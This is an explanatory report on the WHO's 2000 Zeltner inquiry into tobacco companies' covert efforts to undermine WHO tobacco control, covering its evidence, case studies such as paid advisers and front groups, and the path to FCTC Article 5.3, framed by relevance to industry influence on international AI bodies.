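# The Zeltner report on tobacco companies at the World Health Organization, and industry influence on international AI bodies

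## How the inquiry was set up and what its evidence can show

The Zeltner report is the usual name for *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities*, which the World Health Organization (WHO) released on 2 August 2000. A committee of four outside experts, chaired by the Swiss public health official Thomas Zeltner, wrote it after an inquiry into how cigarette companies had tried to weaken WHO in its work against smoking. The committee worked mainly from the companies' internal files, which American lawsuits had made public. It concluded that the companies had for many years deliberately set out to subvert WHO's efforts to control tobacco, and that they had usually hidden their involvement.

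People who suspect an industry of interfering with an international body usually have only circumstantial evidence, such as who paid whom and who sat on which committee. Zeltner and his colleagues could read the memos in which executives made their plans. The case therefore still matters outside public health, including for the international bodies that now assess or set rules for artificial intelligence, among them the scientific panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The tobacco files are far stronger evidence for some claims than for others, so how much of the case applies to AI depends on which claims they support.

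### WHO and tobacco in 1999

WHO is the United Nations agency for health. Its member states govern it through the World Health Assembly, which meets every year, and a smaller Executive Board. A Director-General heads the staff in Geneva, and there are regional offices around the world. WHO relies heavily on outside advisers and expert committees, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) works under its auspices. An industry that wanted to change what WHO did could therefore try to influence delegates, staff, budgets or scientists, and each of these left a different kind of evidence.

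Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became Director-General of WHO in 1998. In July of that year, she created the Tobacco Free Initiative, a special project to coordinate WHO's work on smoking, according to Medicus Mundi's *Tobacco Free Initiative*. WHO estimated that smoking killed more than 4 million people a year and warned that the number might reach 10 million by 2030, CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics* reported on the day the inquiry's findings came out.

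The tobacco companies had more to lose at WHO in 1999 than at any earlier time, because WHO was preparing a treaty and gathering allies. The treaty, which was to be Brundtland's main instrument, was the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), adopted by governments in 2003. In 1999 the World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body, open to all member states, and a working group to prepare draft elements for it. The World Health Organization's *WHO framework convention on tobacco control* records that the working group first met in Geneva from 25 to 29 October 1999. That September, WHO had convened 15 organisations in a new UN task force on tobacco, which it led, according to the World Health Organization's *Tobacco Free Initiative* (1999), a progress report that Brundtland sent to the Executive Board.

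### How the company files became public

*The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999), the published version of a speech by one of the lawyers involved, describes how people suing cigarette companies obtained the companies' internal documents. The first suit was filed in 1954. The companies handed over almost no internal documents through the 1970s, and about 1.7 million pages in the cases of the 1980s. In 1994, the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued to recover the costs of treating smokers. They obtained about 35 million pages in four years.

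The companies resisted handing over documents throughout the case. Their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health" in the requests. The companies fought for sixteen months to withhold the indexes they had made of their own files, and lost in the US Supreme Court. They also tried to withhold documents they called privileged, meaning protected as confidential legal advice or as lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit. The courts held that many of these contained science and no legal advice, and that others fell under an exception for communications connected with a crime or fraud. About 40,000 such documents came out near the end of the trial.

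The two sides settled on 8 May 1998, just as the jury was about to begin deliberating. MPR News' *Minnesota's landmark tobacco settlement is 20 years old* (2018) puts the payment at more than $6.5 billion. The important term for WHO kept two document depositories open to the public, one in Minneapolis and one near Guildford in England that held the files of British American Tobacco (BAT). Walburn estimated that her team had copied only one or two percent of what reached Minneapolis, choosing pages to use as trial exhibits, and she urged researchers to come and read the rest. She and the state's lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, also travelled to Geneva to speak at WHO. Ciresi later told MPR News that a woman from an African country had stood up there and thanked the people of Minnesota, because her country was already using the documents.

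### The committee and its method

In the summer of 1999 Brundtland received an internal report on the files, with evidence that tobacco companies had tried to block public health policy and cut funding for tobacco control within UN organisations. On 12 October, two weeks before the treaty's working group first met, she announced a preliminary inquiry by outside experts.

Zeltner directed the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health. David Kessler was dean of Yale's medical school and had earlier run the US Food and Drug Administration. Anke Martiny, whom the World Bank nominated, headed the German chapter of the anti-corruption group Transparency International and had sat in the German parliament. Fazel Randera was South Africa's Inspector General of Intelligence and a former member of its Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Eight researchers, six of them part-time, searched the documents under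 Ann Witt's direction.

WHO described the committee as independent, and its members served without pay. But Zeltner sat on WHO's Executive Board, and Kessler came from an agency whose regulation the companies were still fighting. Brundtland, who had made tobacco a priority of her term, chose the members and had to approve each interview. These facts don't make the memos any less authentic, but they are relevant because the report is largely about undisclosed interests.

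The committee's terms of reference were to search the formerly secret documents and determine whether, and how far, tobacco companies had tried to influence tobacco control at WHO, at IARC and at any other UN body that expressed an interest. No other UN body expressed an interest, but the committee also identified some documents about the World Bank.

The search ran from 1 January to 30 June 2000. The researchers used two websites, one hosted jointly by several US companies and their trade associations and the other independent. The independent site included some 39,000 of the documents that the companies had tried to withhold in Minnesota, which the US congressman Thomas Bliley had put online. The researchers also searched the two depositories. They began with general terms such as "world health organization" and then searched for the names of people, organisations and strategies that they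 came across. For each relevant document, they recorded the author, title, date, source, and the people and organisations named in it in a database. They then read the document, wrote an abstract and assigned it to one or more categories. They collected over 700 documents this way, each numbered so that a reader could trace a footnote to an image of the page. They wrote six case studies on recurring themes and conducted about a dozen interviews to clarify what particular documents meant.

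The search was purposive, and the committee chose case studies that looked especially suggestive of successful influence or especially good as illustrations. This method is well suited to showing that a practice existed and how it worked, but nobody can infer from the six cases how often such efforts succeeded. The findings also don't extend to the whole industry, because the committee used "tobacco companies" to mean two or more of eight named organisations: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, American Tobacco, Lorillard, BAT and two US industry bodies, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research.

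### What the files leave out

The committee listed gaps in its evidence, most of which would lead it to understate what the companies had done. The lawyers who assembled the archive were investigating the companies' conduct in the United States, so its material on WHO is largely incidental. Most of the documents predate 1995, leaving little evidence from the years just before the inquiry. Later releases have partly filled that gap. The UCSF Industry Documents Library in California now holds the British American Tobacco collection. Its history of the collection, *British American Tobacco Records*, describes papers mainly from 1996 to 2001 in which the company was still working to undermine tobacco control at WHO.

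Searching was laborious even where documents existed. The companies' websites had an index of authors, titles and dates, which was often wrong, but no subject headings and no way to search the text. Attachments had gone missing and some pages were illegible. Searches also could not recover any documents that company officials had destroyed, a gap the committee did not list. Walburn quoted a handwritten note in which a senior Philip Morris research official gave instructions to ship documents to Cologne and promised to destroy any important letters sent to his home.

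Guildford was the worst of the sources. BAT ran the depository, opened it six hours a day and let visitors search only by file name. An average file held around 200 pages, according to the Guildford Archiving Project (2004), a consortium of researchers who later set out to copy all of the roughly 8 million pages in the collection. In Minneapolis, where an independent firm was in charge, photocopies typically took a day. The Zeltner committee waited about eleven weeks for its copies from BAT, which then withheld two documents as privileged even though it had already released them in 1999 to WHO and to the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. Monique Muggli, one of the committee's researchers, later co-wrote a study of the depository, *Big tobacco is watching* (Muggli, LeGresley and Hurt, 2004), whose subtitle accuses BAT of surveillance and concealment there. The report's account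 of BAT is therefore probably less complete than its accounts of the other companies.

Some of the missing evidence was WHO's own. The committee asked for budget files to find out whether companies had played a part in WHO's tobacco programme losing outside funding in the early 1990s. Brundtland's office agreed, but the committee then learned that a search was impractical because WHO had destroyed many of the files and tracked the others so poorly that staff could hardly find them. Because of poor records, the committee also could not verify whether one scientist paid by the companies had ever been a WHO consultant. On questions like these, the company files give only the companies' side, and the WHO records that would show how it responded are missing.

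The documents may also overstate the companies' influence. The committee generally assumed they were genuine, but warned that they record how the companies saw the world. An employee could claim credit for opinions that somebody had held all along. Consultants who want their contracts renewed and managers who want to report results have reason to exaggerate. For instance, a BAT official wrote that a consultant had persuaded WHO's regional office for the Americas to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year, but an official of that office denied that the consultant had any such influence.

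In 2001 WHO published a follow-up study on the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a scientific body with industry funding. A representative of the institute objected that the study relied on Philip Morris memos, which reflected what the company wanted and planned. "If Philip Morris attempted to influence ILSI, the attempt failed," she said, as quoted in *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies*, a news report in the BMJ. She had an interest in saying so, but memos about a company's plans don't show whether the plans worked. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, a later study that used these archives to examine how companies dealt with an American scientific committee, concedes that the written record alone could not prove that what the companies presented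 had produced a particular outcome.

When the companies replied in August 2000, they disputed whether their conduct was illegitimate and whether it had influenced WHO. They did not deny the accusations, Time reported. Philip Morris admitted paying scientists to attend WHO meetings but maintained that it had done nothing improper, while BAT complained that the committee had misrepresented legitimate lobbying. Philip Morris also insisted, according to CBS News, that it had neither altered WHO's health messages nor obstructed any of its initiatives.

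### Attempt, success and unknown outcome

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that may affect a person's impartiality, whether or not it does. An adviser who takes a company's money but still judges impartially has a conflict of interest. A front group is an organisation that appears independent but is funded or directed by an industry that hides its role. Saloojee and Dagli, in *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health*, counted front groups among the tobacco industry's regular methods, alongside hired scientists, lobbyists and gifts to political parties.

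Capture is a much more serious charge, because it means that a public body has come to serve the industry it oversees or assesses instead of the public. The Zeltner evidence does not support that charge against WHO as a whole. The companies regarded WHO as one of their leading enemies and paid people to attack it in the press, which they would have had little need to do if they had captured it.

The evidence contains a long list of attempts, which need to be sorted by result. An attempt means that a company took steps to change what a body decided, spent or published, whether or not they worked. An attempt counts as a success if the change the company wanted took place and something other than the company's own claims of credit links that change to its actions. The outcome is unknown if the change took place but that link is missing, or if nobody can establish what happened. The committee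 wrote that some strategies had succeeded, that others had not, and that in some cases it could not tell. A single campaign can belong in more than one category. For example, companies failed to alter the results of an IARC study on passive smoking but did get journalists around the world to misreport them.

WHO's own documents do not consistently distinguish attempts at influence from their results. The terms of reference asked about attempts. Brundtland, in her November 1999 report to the Executive Board, described the inquiry as being about whether the industry had "exercised undue influence", which is a question about results. In April 2001, the WHO secretariat told the World Health Assembly in *Tobacco control* (2001) that the committee had examined whether industry practices had adversely affected WHO's policies, and had concluded that companies had planned and implemented strategies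 to discredit and impede WHO's work. That conclusion does not establish whether the policies were affected, because a company can fully implement a strategy without achieving its aim.

The committee found so many attempted and successful acts in a limited search that it thought it "reasonable to believe" that the companies' subversion had caused significant harm. It was inferring an effect from the scale of the effort. The inference is plausible, since experienced executives do not usually keep paying for years for something they think is useless, but it does not show that any particular WHO decision would have gone differently. The committee added that the number of lives damaged or lost might never be quantified, and with so many of WHO's budget files destroyed, it is hard to see how anyone could begin to estimate it.

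## The routes by which tobacco companies tried to influence WHO

### The Boca Raton plan

In late November 1988, senior corporate affairs staff of Philip Morris met for five days in Boca Raton, Florida, to plan the coming year. Geoffrey Bible, who ran the company's international business and later became chief executive of the group, then sent a memo assigning staff to deal with 26 threats. According to the committee's report, WHO's tobacco programme came first, ahead of threats such as cigarette taxes, advertising restrictions and smoking bans on aeroplanes. Bible wrote that WHO had "extraordinary influence on government and consumers" and that the company had to steer it back to its "prescribed mandate".

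A paper from January 1989 proposed targeting WHO's management and budget, each of its six regional offices, and single issues such as women's smoking. Its unnamed author thought this would require a "parallel superstructure" to match WHO's own. Bible wanted to build it partly from two existing industry bodies, which would start lobbying: INFOTAB, the companies' shared information centre, and CORESTA, their research organisation.

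Tobacco companies also worked through front groups. Andrew Whist, the Philip Morris vice-president in charge of the WHO part of the plan, headed three non-profit organisations through which the company met ministers and diplomats. One of them, the New York Society for International Affairs, had offices that Whist described as "a chair in my apartment", and it got 98 percent of its contributions between 1991 and 1995 from Philip Morris.

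Staff reported progress every two months until October 1989. One report listed as an accomplishment that WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office had dropped tar and nicotine reductions from its programme, but the committee gave no other evidence connecting Philip Morris with that decision. The plan seems to have lasted a year, but parts of its hidden network of organisations were still active in 2000, and the committee thought this network mattered more than any single policy result.

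### Paid advisers

The committee was most concerned about people who advised WHO while tobacco companies paid them. Its best-documented case involved fungicides called EBDCs, which protect tobacco and other crops from mould. During the 1980s, evidence mounted that ethylene thiourea (ETU), which forms when EBDCs break down, causes cancer. In September 1989, the American manufacturers cancelled many uses of the fungicides, including all uses on tobacco.

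The next threat to the tobacco companies was the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, a panel through which WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) set safety standards. Manufacturers would have an international standard to rely on if the panel named a safe level of intake, but they might stop making the pesticides if it found that no level was safe.

CORESTA hired Gaston Vettorazzi, who had run the panel's secretariat at WHO until he retired in 1988. In spring 1991 he wrote safety reviews of the fungicides, which tobacco industry scientists revised. He initially concluded that ETU "is not a carcinogen". In January 1992, CORESTA's board allowed him to send the reviews to the panel under the name of the International Toxicology Information Centre, without mentioning CORESTA. WHO staff then invited him back as a temporary adviser. He asked CORESTA to fund the work, and over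 the next two years it paid him nearly $100,000 while he reviewed pesticides at WHO and helped the panel evaluate the EBDCs. Nobody told WHO about the money. The committee pointed out that WHO was short of funds, so its officials had an obvious reason not to ask how such an inexpensive adviser was supporting himself.

In November 1993, the panel set a safe intake level for ETU. Its scientific conclusions matched Vettorazzi's reports and differed from those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and CORESTA celebrated the result as a major victory. The industry had placed a paid adviser inside a UN standard-setting process without disclosing it, but it is unknown whether he changed the standard. The panel kept too few records to show how it reached its decision, and its members might have read the evidence the same way without him. The committee doubted Vettorazzi's interpretation of the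 science but could not reach a firm view on whether the fungicides were safe.

In Paul Dietrich's case, even the payments are in dispute. Dietrich, an American lawyer, was president of the Institute for International Health and Development, affiliated with the Catholic University of America. Every May from 1988 to 1992, shortly before or during the World Health Assembly, he published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *International Herald Tribune* that accused WHO of bureaucratic waste and of neglecting diseases such as malaria. Philip Morris counted the 1989 article among its achievements under the Boca Raton plan. The committee acknowledged that many people with no connection to tobacco were making similar criticisms of WHO, but readers of the articles could not see Dietrich's interest in making them.

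In 1990 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also WHO's regional office for the Americas, appointed Dietrich to its Development Committee. The following year he wrote to BAT offering advice and information about WHO and PAHO for $240 an hour, which he estimated would come to $3,840 a month. He later sent a bill for his consulting fees from June to September 1992. Sharon Boyse, a BAT official, credited Dietrich with persuading PAHO to drop tobacco from its priorities.

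Dietrich told the inquiry that he had never received money from the industry. He said that Boyse had telephoned him about his work and then taken credit for it inside BAT, and that the letter about fees might have been a blind mailing to his law firm's contacts. His account is hard to reconcile with the existence of a bill. PAHO's denial is more persuasive. Richard Leclair, its head of information at the time, said that the Development Committee met twice a year to discuss how to fund communications projects, and that tobacco never came up. Dietrich did write to BAT in December 1992 that he was trying to redirect PAHO's priorities away from "life-style issues", but the only evidence that he succeeded is Boyse's claim.

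The committee also named four scientists and economists who, according to company files, had been consultants to both the industry and WHO. It could not establish whether any had held both roles at once. One was an agricultural economist whose WHO colleagues knew about his work for the industry.

### Other UN agencies and member states

The companies expected UN bodies concerned with farming and trade to be more sympathetic. They called the FAO, which had long supported tobacco growing, a "natural ally". When the FAO began to back WHO's position in 1980, the companies' international council hired a former UN official, Niki Hauser, to find out how much influence WHO had over the FAO. In 1983, Hauser invited FAO staff and delegates from tobacco-growing countries to a hotel in Rome to hear about the crop's economic benefits.

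An INFOTAB official later took credit for two FAO reports published in 1989, one of which forecast that demand for tobacco would rise until 2000. In 1994 the FAO stated that poverty and malnutrition might endanger more people in developing countries than tobacco did, and a lobbyist for the growers reported that the FAO was "on side". The FAO might have taken these positions anyway, given its history, and the committee did not determine how much the lobbying contributed.

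The World Bank was less receptive. In 1991 it adopted a guideline against supporting activities that increase tobacco use. Two BAT officials went to Washington the next year to win it over, but one of them admitted afterwards that they had probably not met anyone senior enough. In 1999 the Bank published *Curbing the Epidemic*, which concluded that tobacco control improves health without harming economies. *Mechanisms of influence* (Freeman and Winstanley, 2019) describes how the industry hired public relations firms, consultants and academics to discredit that report, and calls the effort a near total failure.

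Tobacco companies did much of their lobbying in the name of farmers. The International Tobacco Growers' Association was a weak trade association until cigarette manufacturers began to finance it. In a 1988 memo, an industry official wrote that the manufacturers would control its main funding through INFOTAB and that it could "'front' for our third world lobby activities at WHO". Ministers and delegates who met its representatives saw growers defending their livelihoods and could not easily learn who was paying for the campaign.

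Before the 1986 World Health Assembly voted on a resolution against tobacco, INFOTAB coordinated lobbying in 38 countries. In Zimbabwe, tobacco growers failed to convince the health minister, so they went to the agriculture minister and sent a former agriculture minister to see the prime minister. The Assembly still adopted the resolution unanimously, and the companies had to settle for the reservations expressed by more than twenty delegates from developing countries.

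INFOTAB planned to approach about 50 delegates to the 1988 World Health Assembly. Heatherwick Ntaba, Malawi's chief of health services, told the Assembly that WHO was fighting the diseases of the affluent North at the expense of the poor South. He had discussed the economic risks of WHO's policy with a Philip Morris employee that January, and his family had a tobacco farm. The committee did not identify any decision that his speech changed.

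The companies got what they wanted in 1992, when the Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Malawi and other African producers, that asked for a wider UN review of tobacco's economic importance. The resolution led to a "focal point" on tobacco within the UN's trade and development body. A report in BAT's files claimed that the industry's lobbying had played an "important, albeit unquantifiable" role. But Neil Collishaw, who directed WHO's tobacco work in the mid-1990s, told the committee that the focal point was "basically neither helpful nor hurtful". The UN closed the focal point in 1999.

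The governments that defended tobacco had their own economic reasons for doing so. An industry paper quoted an FAO report from the early 1980s that put tobacco's share of agricultural income in Zimbabwe at 25 percent. Another paper, prepared for BAT, observed that WHO found it hard to suggest any good alternative crop. The World Bank expected most countries to lose no jobs overall if smoking declined, but it made an exception for a very few farming economies that depended heavily on tobacco. A health official from Malawi could have opposed WHO's programme without any prompting from the industry. The committee accepted that these concerns were legitimate and that industry representatives had mostly argued their case openly. It objected to the hidden sponsorship of groups such as the growers' association.

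### The passive-smoking study

In 1988, IARC began a large European study of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in people who have never smoked. The companies feared that if such a respected agency found that it does, new smoking restrictions would follow. In 1993, Philip Morris launched a campaign to delay the study, influence the wording of its conclusions, and limit its effect on regulation and public opinion.

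Outside scientists, many of whom concealed their tobacco funding, contacted the investigators. Through these scientists, the companies obtained confidential information about preliminary results and how IARC was likely to interpret them. The companies also considered pressing the 16 governments that funded IARC to change its priorities, and they promoted standards for epidemiology that would have stopped regulators from relying on such studies. They appear to have abandoned their attempts to cancel or delay the study and to get those standards generally accepted. The committee concluded that none of this had altered the study's analysis or results.

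Paolo Boffetta and colleagues published those results in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 1998. The study compared 650 people with lung cancer and 1,542 people without it. For people whose spouses smoked, the odds ratio was 1.16. Because lung cancer is rare, this means their estimated risk was about 16 percent higher than that of people whose spouses did not smoke. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.93 to 1.44. For smoke at work, the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.45. The study found no increase in risk from exposure in childhood.

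A relative risk of 1.00 means no effect. The interval for spouses includes 1.00, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, and chance remains a possible explanation. But the interval runs from a 7 percent reduction in risk to a 44 percent increase. In ratio terms, 1.35 is as far above the estimate of 1.16 as 1.00 is below it, so the data fit a true increase of 35 percent about as well as they fit no increase.

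The uncertainty was largely due to the sample size. On a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard error of about 0.11. With the same estimate of 1.16, a standard error just under 0.076 would have made the result statistically significant. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study a little more than twice as large would have been enough.

Journalists around the world nevertheless reported that the study had shown no increased risk. The committee attributed this to an elaborate media campaign in which the companies distorted the statistics, and judged it the most successful part of their effort against IARC. The distortion only required shortening "no statistically significant increase" to "no increase". NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs* reported that in August 2000 BAT still maintained that the study had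 "quite simply failed to demonstrate any statistically significant increase in nonsmokers' risks". That fairly describes the main estimates, but it does not answer the charge, which was about stories that said there was no risk.

In 2002 an IARC working group reviewed the combined evidence from many studies and classified passive smoking as carcinogenic to humans, the agency's highest category. It estimated that having a spouse who smoked raised the risk of lung cancer by about 20 percent for women and 30 percent for men, which was close to the 1998 estimate.

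### Budgets and diversions

WHO's tobacco programme was small and depended on a single donor. A 1991 paper prepared for BAT put its income from WHO's regular budget at $80,000 a year, "hardly enough to pay for two secretaries". Most of its money, about $600,000 every two years, came from the Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation. Philip Morris's January 1989 strategy paper recommended exploring ways of "containing funding from private sources", and in March the company's staff reported that they were gathering information on WHO's outside contributors.

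The programme's share of the foundation's money fell to $300,000 for 1994–95 and to nothing for 1996–97, and WHO's leprosy programme received the funds instead. Nobody told the tobacco staff why. Philip Morris had wanted this outcome, but four years passed between the memo and the news of the first cut, and WHO's files were missing, so the committee could not connect the two.

Companies also gave money to gain access. In 1971, Philip Morris proposed to fund a WHO vaccine programme in Guatemala as "an opportunity to penetrate the bureaucratic structure of WHO". The company contributed $5,000 in 1995 to a task force that was helping WHO judge whether anethole, which manufacturers add to both food and tobacco, was safe. A year later, the task force decided not to count tobacco when it assessed people's exposure to anethole. The gift was less than 1 percent of the $600,000 the task force had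 to raise, and the Zeltner committee did not know whether it had influenced the decision.

Other plans were meant to divert press attention. A 1989 paper in BAT's files proposed a $4–6 million televised conference on children's health to draw coverage away from WHO's annual day against smoking and start a debate about redefining WHO's mandate. The conference apparently never took place.

The most elaborate schemes concerned the Eighth World Conference on Tobacco OR Health, which WHO sponsored in Buenos Aires in 1992. BAT and Philip Morris wanted to undermine the conference. Industry representatives planned to hold a football match on the day former US president Jimmy Carter arrived, to have reporters question Senator Edward Kennedy about alcohol and allegations of sexual harassment, and to train journalists to take over press conferences. Dietrich wrote to BAT that a television special on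 childhood vaccination, starring the singer Gloria Estefan, would focus the press on a different health priority in the month before the conference.

The committee searched media archives and interviewed some of the people involved, but found little evidence that most of these plans had gone ahead. The television special did go ahead, with PAHO's sponsorship. Dietrich said he had helped produce it and that the industry had not been involved, while PAHO officials said Dietrich had not been involved either. PAHO had its own reasons to promote vaccination and did not know that anyone hoped to use the programme against the conference. It is not known whether the broadcast reduced coverage of the conference.

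### How the companies replied

BAT's main defence in August 2000 was that WHO had shut tobacco companies out of policymaking. In a statement that NNBW quoted, the company said it was therefore "only natural and perfectly legitimate" to bring information into WHO's debates, "sometimes through third parties". A BAT spokeswoman also complained to the Associated Press about "rehashing old ground", according to CBS News. David Davies, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said some of the documents reflected an approach the company would no longer take. Philip Morris expressed regret for the "polarized and unproductive environment" that had produced them.

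BAT's argument is reasonable for the economic briefings, where delegates generally knew they were listening to the tobacco industry, but it does not explain why the companies so often hid their role. People cannot allow for a speaker's work for a cigarette company if they don't know about it. Exclusion from debates also does not justify paying someone who was taking part in the process as a WHO adviser, as CORESTA did with Vettorazzi.

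Philip Morris denied that it had obstructed WHO but did not address whether it had tried to, which Bible's memo and the strategy papers that followed make difficult to deny. The committee had itself reached no conclusion about whether several of the attempts to influence WHO had succeeded. In the replies that these news reports carried, neither company explained the payments to Vettorazzi or said what had come of the 1989 research into WHO's donors.

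## From the report's recommendations to Article 5.3

The committee made 58 recommendations, most of them about WHO's own conduct. WHO's general rules on conflicts of interest took up two pages and, as the committee understood them, covered employees and consultants but not temporary advisers or members of expert committees. Vettorazzi had been a temporary adviser while CORESTA was paying him. Only the most senior officials had to declare their financial interests every year.

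Chapter X of the World Health Organization report contains all 58, which fall into six groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting, disclosure and ethics rules | 19 | Vet candidates for industry ties; appoint an ombudsman; refuse anyone with a substantial financial link to tobacco |
| Moves between WHO and industry | 5 | Bar former staff from contacting WHO for a tobacco company for two years; refuse staff on loan from the industry |
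| Protection of research | 17 | Make scientists disclose industry funding; keep minutes when setting standards; deny recent industry employees a vote in any IARC review of passive smoking |
| Further inquiries | 5 | Urge governments and other UN bodies to investigate; re-examine the pesticide decisions that Vettorazzi might have influenced |
| Monitoring | 2 | Report regularly on the companies' conduct; expose front groups |
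| Publicity, UN policy and help for governments | 10 | Campaign for the treaty; address the economic worries of tobacco-growing countries; advise governments on legal action |

The committee would have let WHO appoint someone with industry ties if that person's contribution was essential. It was more cautious about government delegates, whom WHO does not choose. It proposed that the World Health Assembly discuss whether member states had adequate ways to make delegates' ties to tobacco companies transparent, and that WHO encourage those states to take any further steps needed to avoid inappropriate ties.

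All the ethics rules applied only to tobacco, because the committee considered other industries outside its mandate. It also declined to define "tobacco industry", arguing that if WHO simply listed the big manufacturers, they would immediately use surrogates to get around the rules.

### What WHO had done by April 2001

Eight months after the release, the World Health Organization secretariat gave the Assembly a two-page account of its response. Experts, consultants and advisers now had to sign a declaration of interest before WHO appointed them. WHO had also held a meeting in Amman on lawsuits and public inquiries as tools of tobacco control. There, the director of its Eastern Mediterranean office released the first part of a report on what the companies had done in that region. The secretariat passed on the committee's questions about delegates and about non-governmental organisations with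 industry ties.

The account did not mention the ombudsman, the two-year ban or the review of pesticide decisions. The account was short, so these omissions do not prove that WHO had dropped them, but they leave the declaration form as the clearest change to WHO's own rules in those months. A form depends on the honesty of the person signing it. Dietrich told the inquiry that he had never received industry money and would presumably have written the same on a form, so WHO would have needed other evidence to check his answer.

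WHO continued to listen to tobacco companies after the report. In October 2000 its new advisory committee on tobacco product regulation held its first meeting, and WHO invited selected companies to explain what they were doing to make their products less harmful. Two companies presented their views under their own names at the next meeting, in Atlanta. The Zeltner committee had found that in many earlier contacts, companies had not used their own names.

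### From the public hearings to the treaty

The committee had asked WHO to publish its report before the public hearings on the treaty in October 2000, and WHO published it two months before they began. The hearings lasted two days. According to WHO, 144 organisations testified and it received 514 written submissions. Most tobacco companies questioned whether one set of global rules was appropriate, citing national sovereignty and their own self-regulation. Representatives of 148 member states then began negotiating the treaty.

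On 22 May 2001, the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA54.18, *Transparency in tobacco control process*. The Assembly noted the committee's findings "with great concern" and urged governments to be aware of any ties between the tobacco industry and members of their delegations. It also asked WHO to keep governments informed about the industry's activities. The resolution did not require anyone to publish such ties or to exclude delegates who had them.

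The Assembly also described the findings more broadly than the committee had. The committee wrote that tobacco companies, by which it meant organisations on a list of eight, had set out to subvert WHO's work. It had treated influence on national policies as beyond its scope. The resolution instead described a finding that "the tobacco industry" had meant to subvert "the role of governments and of WHO". That may well be true, and the committee had seen documents suggesting it, but it had not investigated the question.

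By the summer of 2002 the draft treaty contained a forerunner of Article 5.3. India Environment Portal's *Towards global tobacco control* (2002) summarised it as telling governments to avoid "undue interference" from the industry when carrying out health policies. The final text, which negotiators agreed on 1 March 2003 and the Assembly adopted that May, no longer requires anyone to decide which interference is undue.

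### Did the report lead to Article 5.3?

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 paper, states outright that revelations from the tobacco industry's documents led to the inclusion of Article 5.3. It credits the documents as a whole, and the Zeltner committee was only one of their readers. The paper also attributes to Article 5.3 the statement that the industry and public health have a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". That phrase comes from guidelines that governments adopted five years after the treaty, and the treaty's own language is milder.

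Official texts connect the committee with the treaty. In the treaty's preamble, governments recognise the need to "be alert to any efforts by the tobacco industry" to subvert tobacco control. The 2001 resolution that cited the committee had used the same words. Article 5.3 itself cites no sources, but the 2008 guidelines on it open by quoting that resolution and include the Zeltner report in their reading list.

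Others also wanted to protect health policy from the industry. The Minnesota documents had been open to any researcher since 1998, and WHO's regional offices for the Eastern Mediterranean and the Americas published their own studies of them during the negotiations. In January 2003 Third World Network reported that campaign groups including Infact, an American organisation opposed to corporate abuses, welcomed the draft's protection of health policy from the industry.

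The committee had not asked for such a clause either. Its last recommendation was that WHO consider whether monitoring of the industry's conduct "could be proposed as an element" of the treaty. Articles 12(c) and 20.4(c) are closer to that request than Article 5.3 is. Article 12(c) covers public access to information about the industry, and Article 20.4(c) covers collecting such information internationally.

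The committee's proposals for WHO's staff resemble what the 2008 guidelines recommend for governments: no gifts from the industry, no industry employees on advisory bodies, and notice when an official plans to take an industry job. Any strict code on conflicts of interest might contain these rules, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. The committee helped to put industry interference on the treaty's agenda, but saying that its report "led to" Article 5.3 is too strong, because nothing in these texts shows that governments would have left the clause out without the report.

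### How the article works

Under Article 5.3, governments that set or carry out tobacco control policies "shall act" to shield those policies from the tobacco industry's interests, commercial or otherwise, and must do so "in accordance with national law". "Shall act" creates a legal duty, but the article does not specify what governments must do, and it does not itself ban any meeting, donation or appointment. The reference to national law allows a government to respect its own constitution, for instance on the right to lobby or to fund political parties. It also gives a reluctant government an argument for doing little.

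WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* provide the detail. The parties to the treaty, which are states and other bodies such as the European Union, adopted them unanimously in Durban in November 2008. The guidelines encourage parties to follow the recommendations "to the extent possible", so the recommendations are less binding than the article.

The guidelines are based on four principles. The first is that the conflict between the tobacco industry's interests and public health is irreconcilable. The others are that governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry, should require the industry to be accountable and transparent too, and should give it no incentives to set up or run its business, because its products are lethal.

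Eight recommendations follow, which Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, count as 34 when broken into their parts. Governments should:

1. tell officials and the public about the harm tobacco does and how the industry interferes;
2. limit contact with the industry and make any remaining contact transparent;
3. reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with it;
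4. prevent conflicts of interest among officials;
5. require the industry to provide accurate information;
6. stop treating its charitable projects as socially responsible, and regulate them where possible;
7. give it no preferential treatment;
8. treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

Officials should meet the industry only "when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it and its products. Whenever possible, they should meet in public, for example at a hearing, or publish a record afterwards. A health ministry can therefore ask a manufacturer what is in its cigarettes, but it should not accept the manufacturer's help drafting the law on ingredients.

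### Disclosure and exclusion

A disclosure rule lets people with an interest take part as long as they declare it, while an exclusion rule keeps them out even if they do. If WHO had enforced disclosure in 1992, Vettorazzi could have advised the pesticide panel as a known consultant to CORESTA, and the panel's members could have read his reviews with that in mind. An exclusion rule would have barred him from advising the panel.

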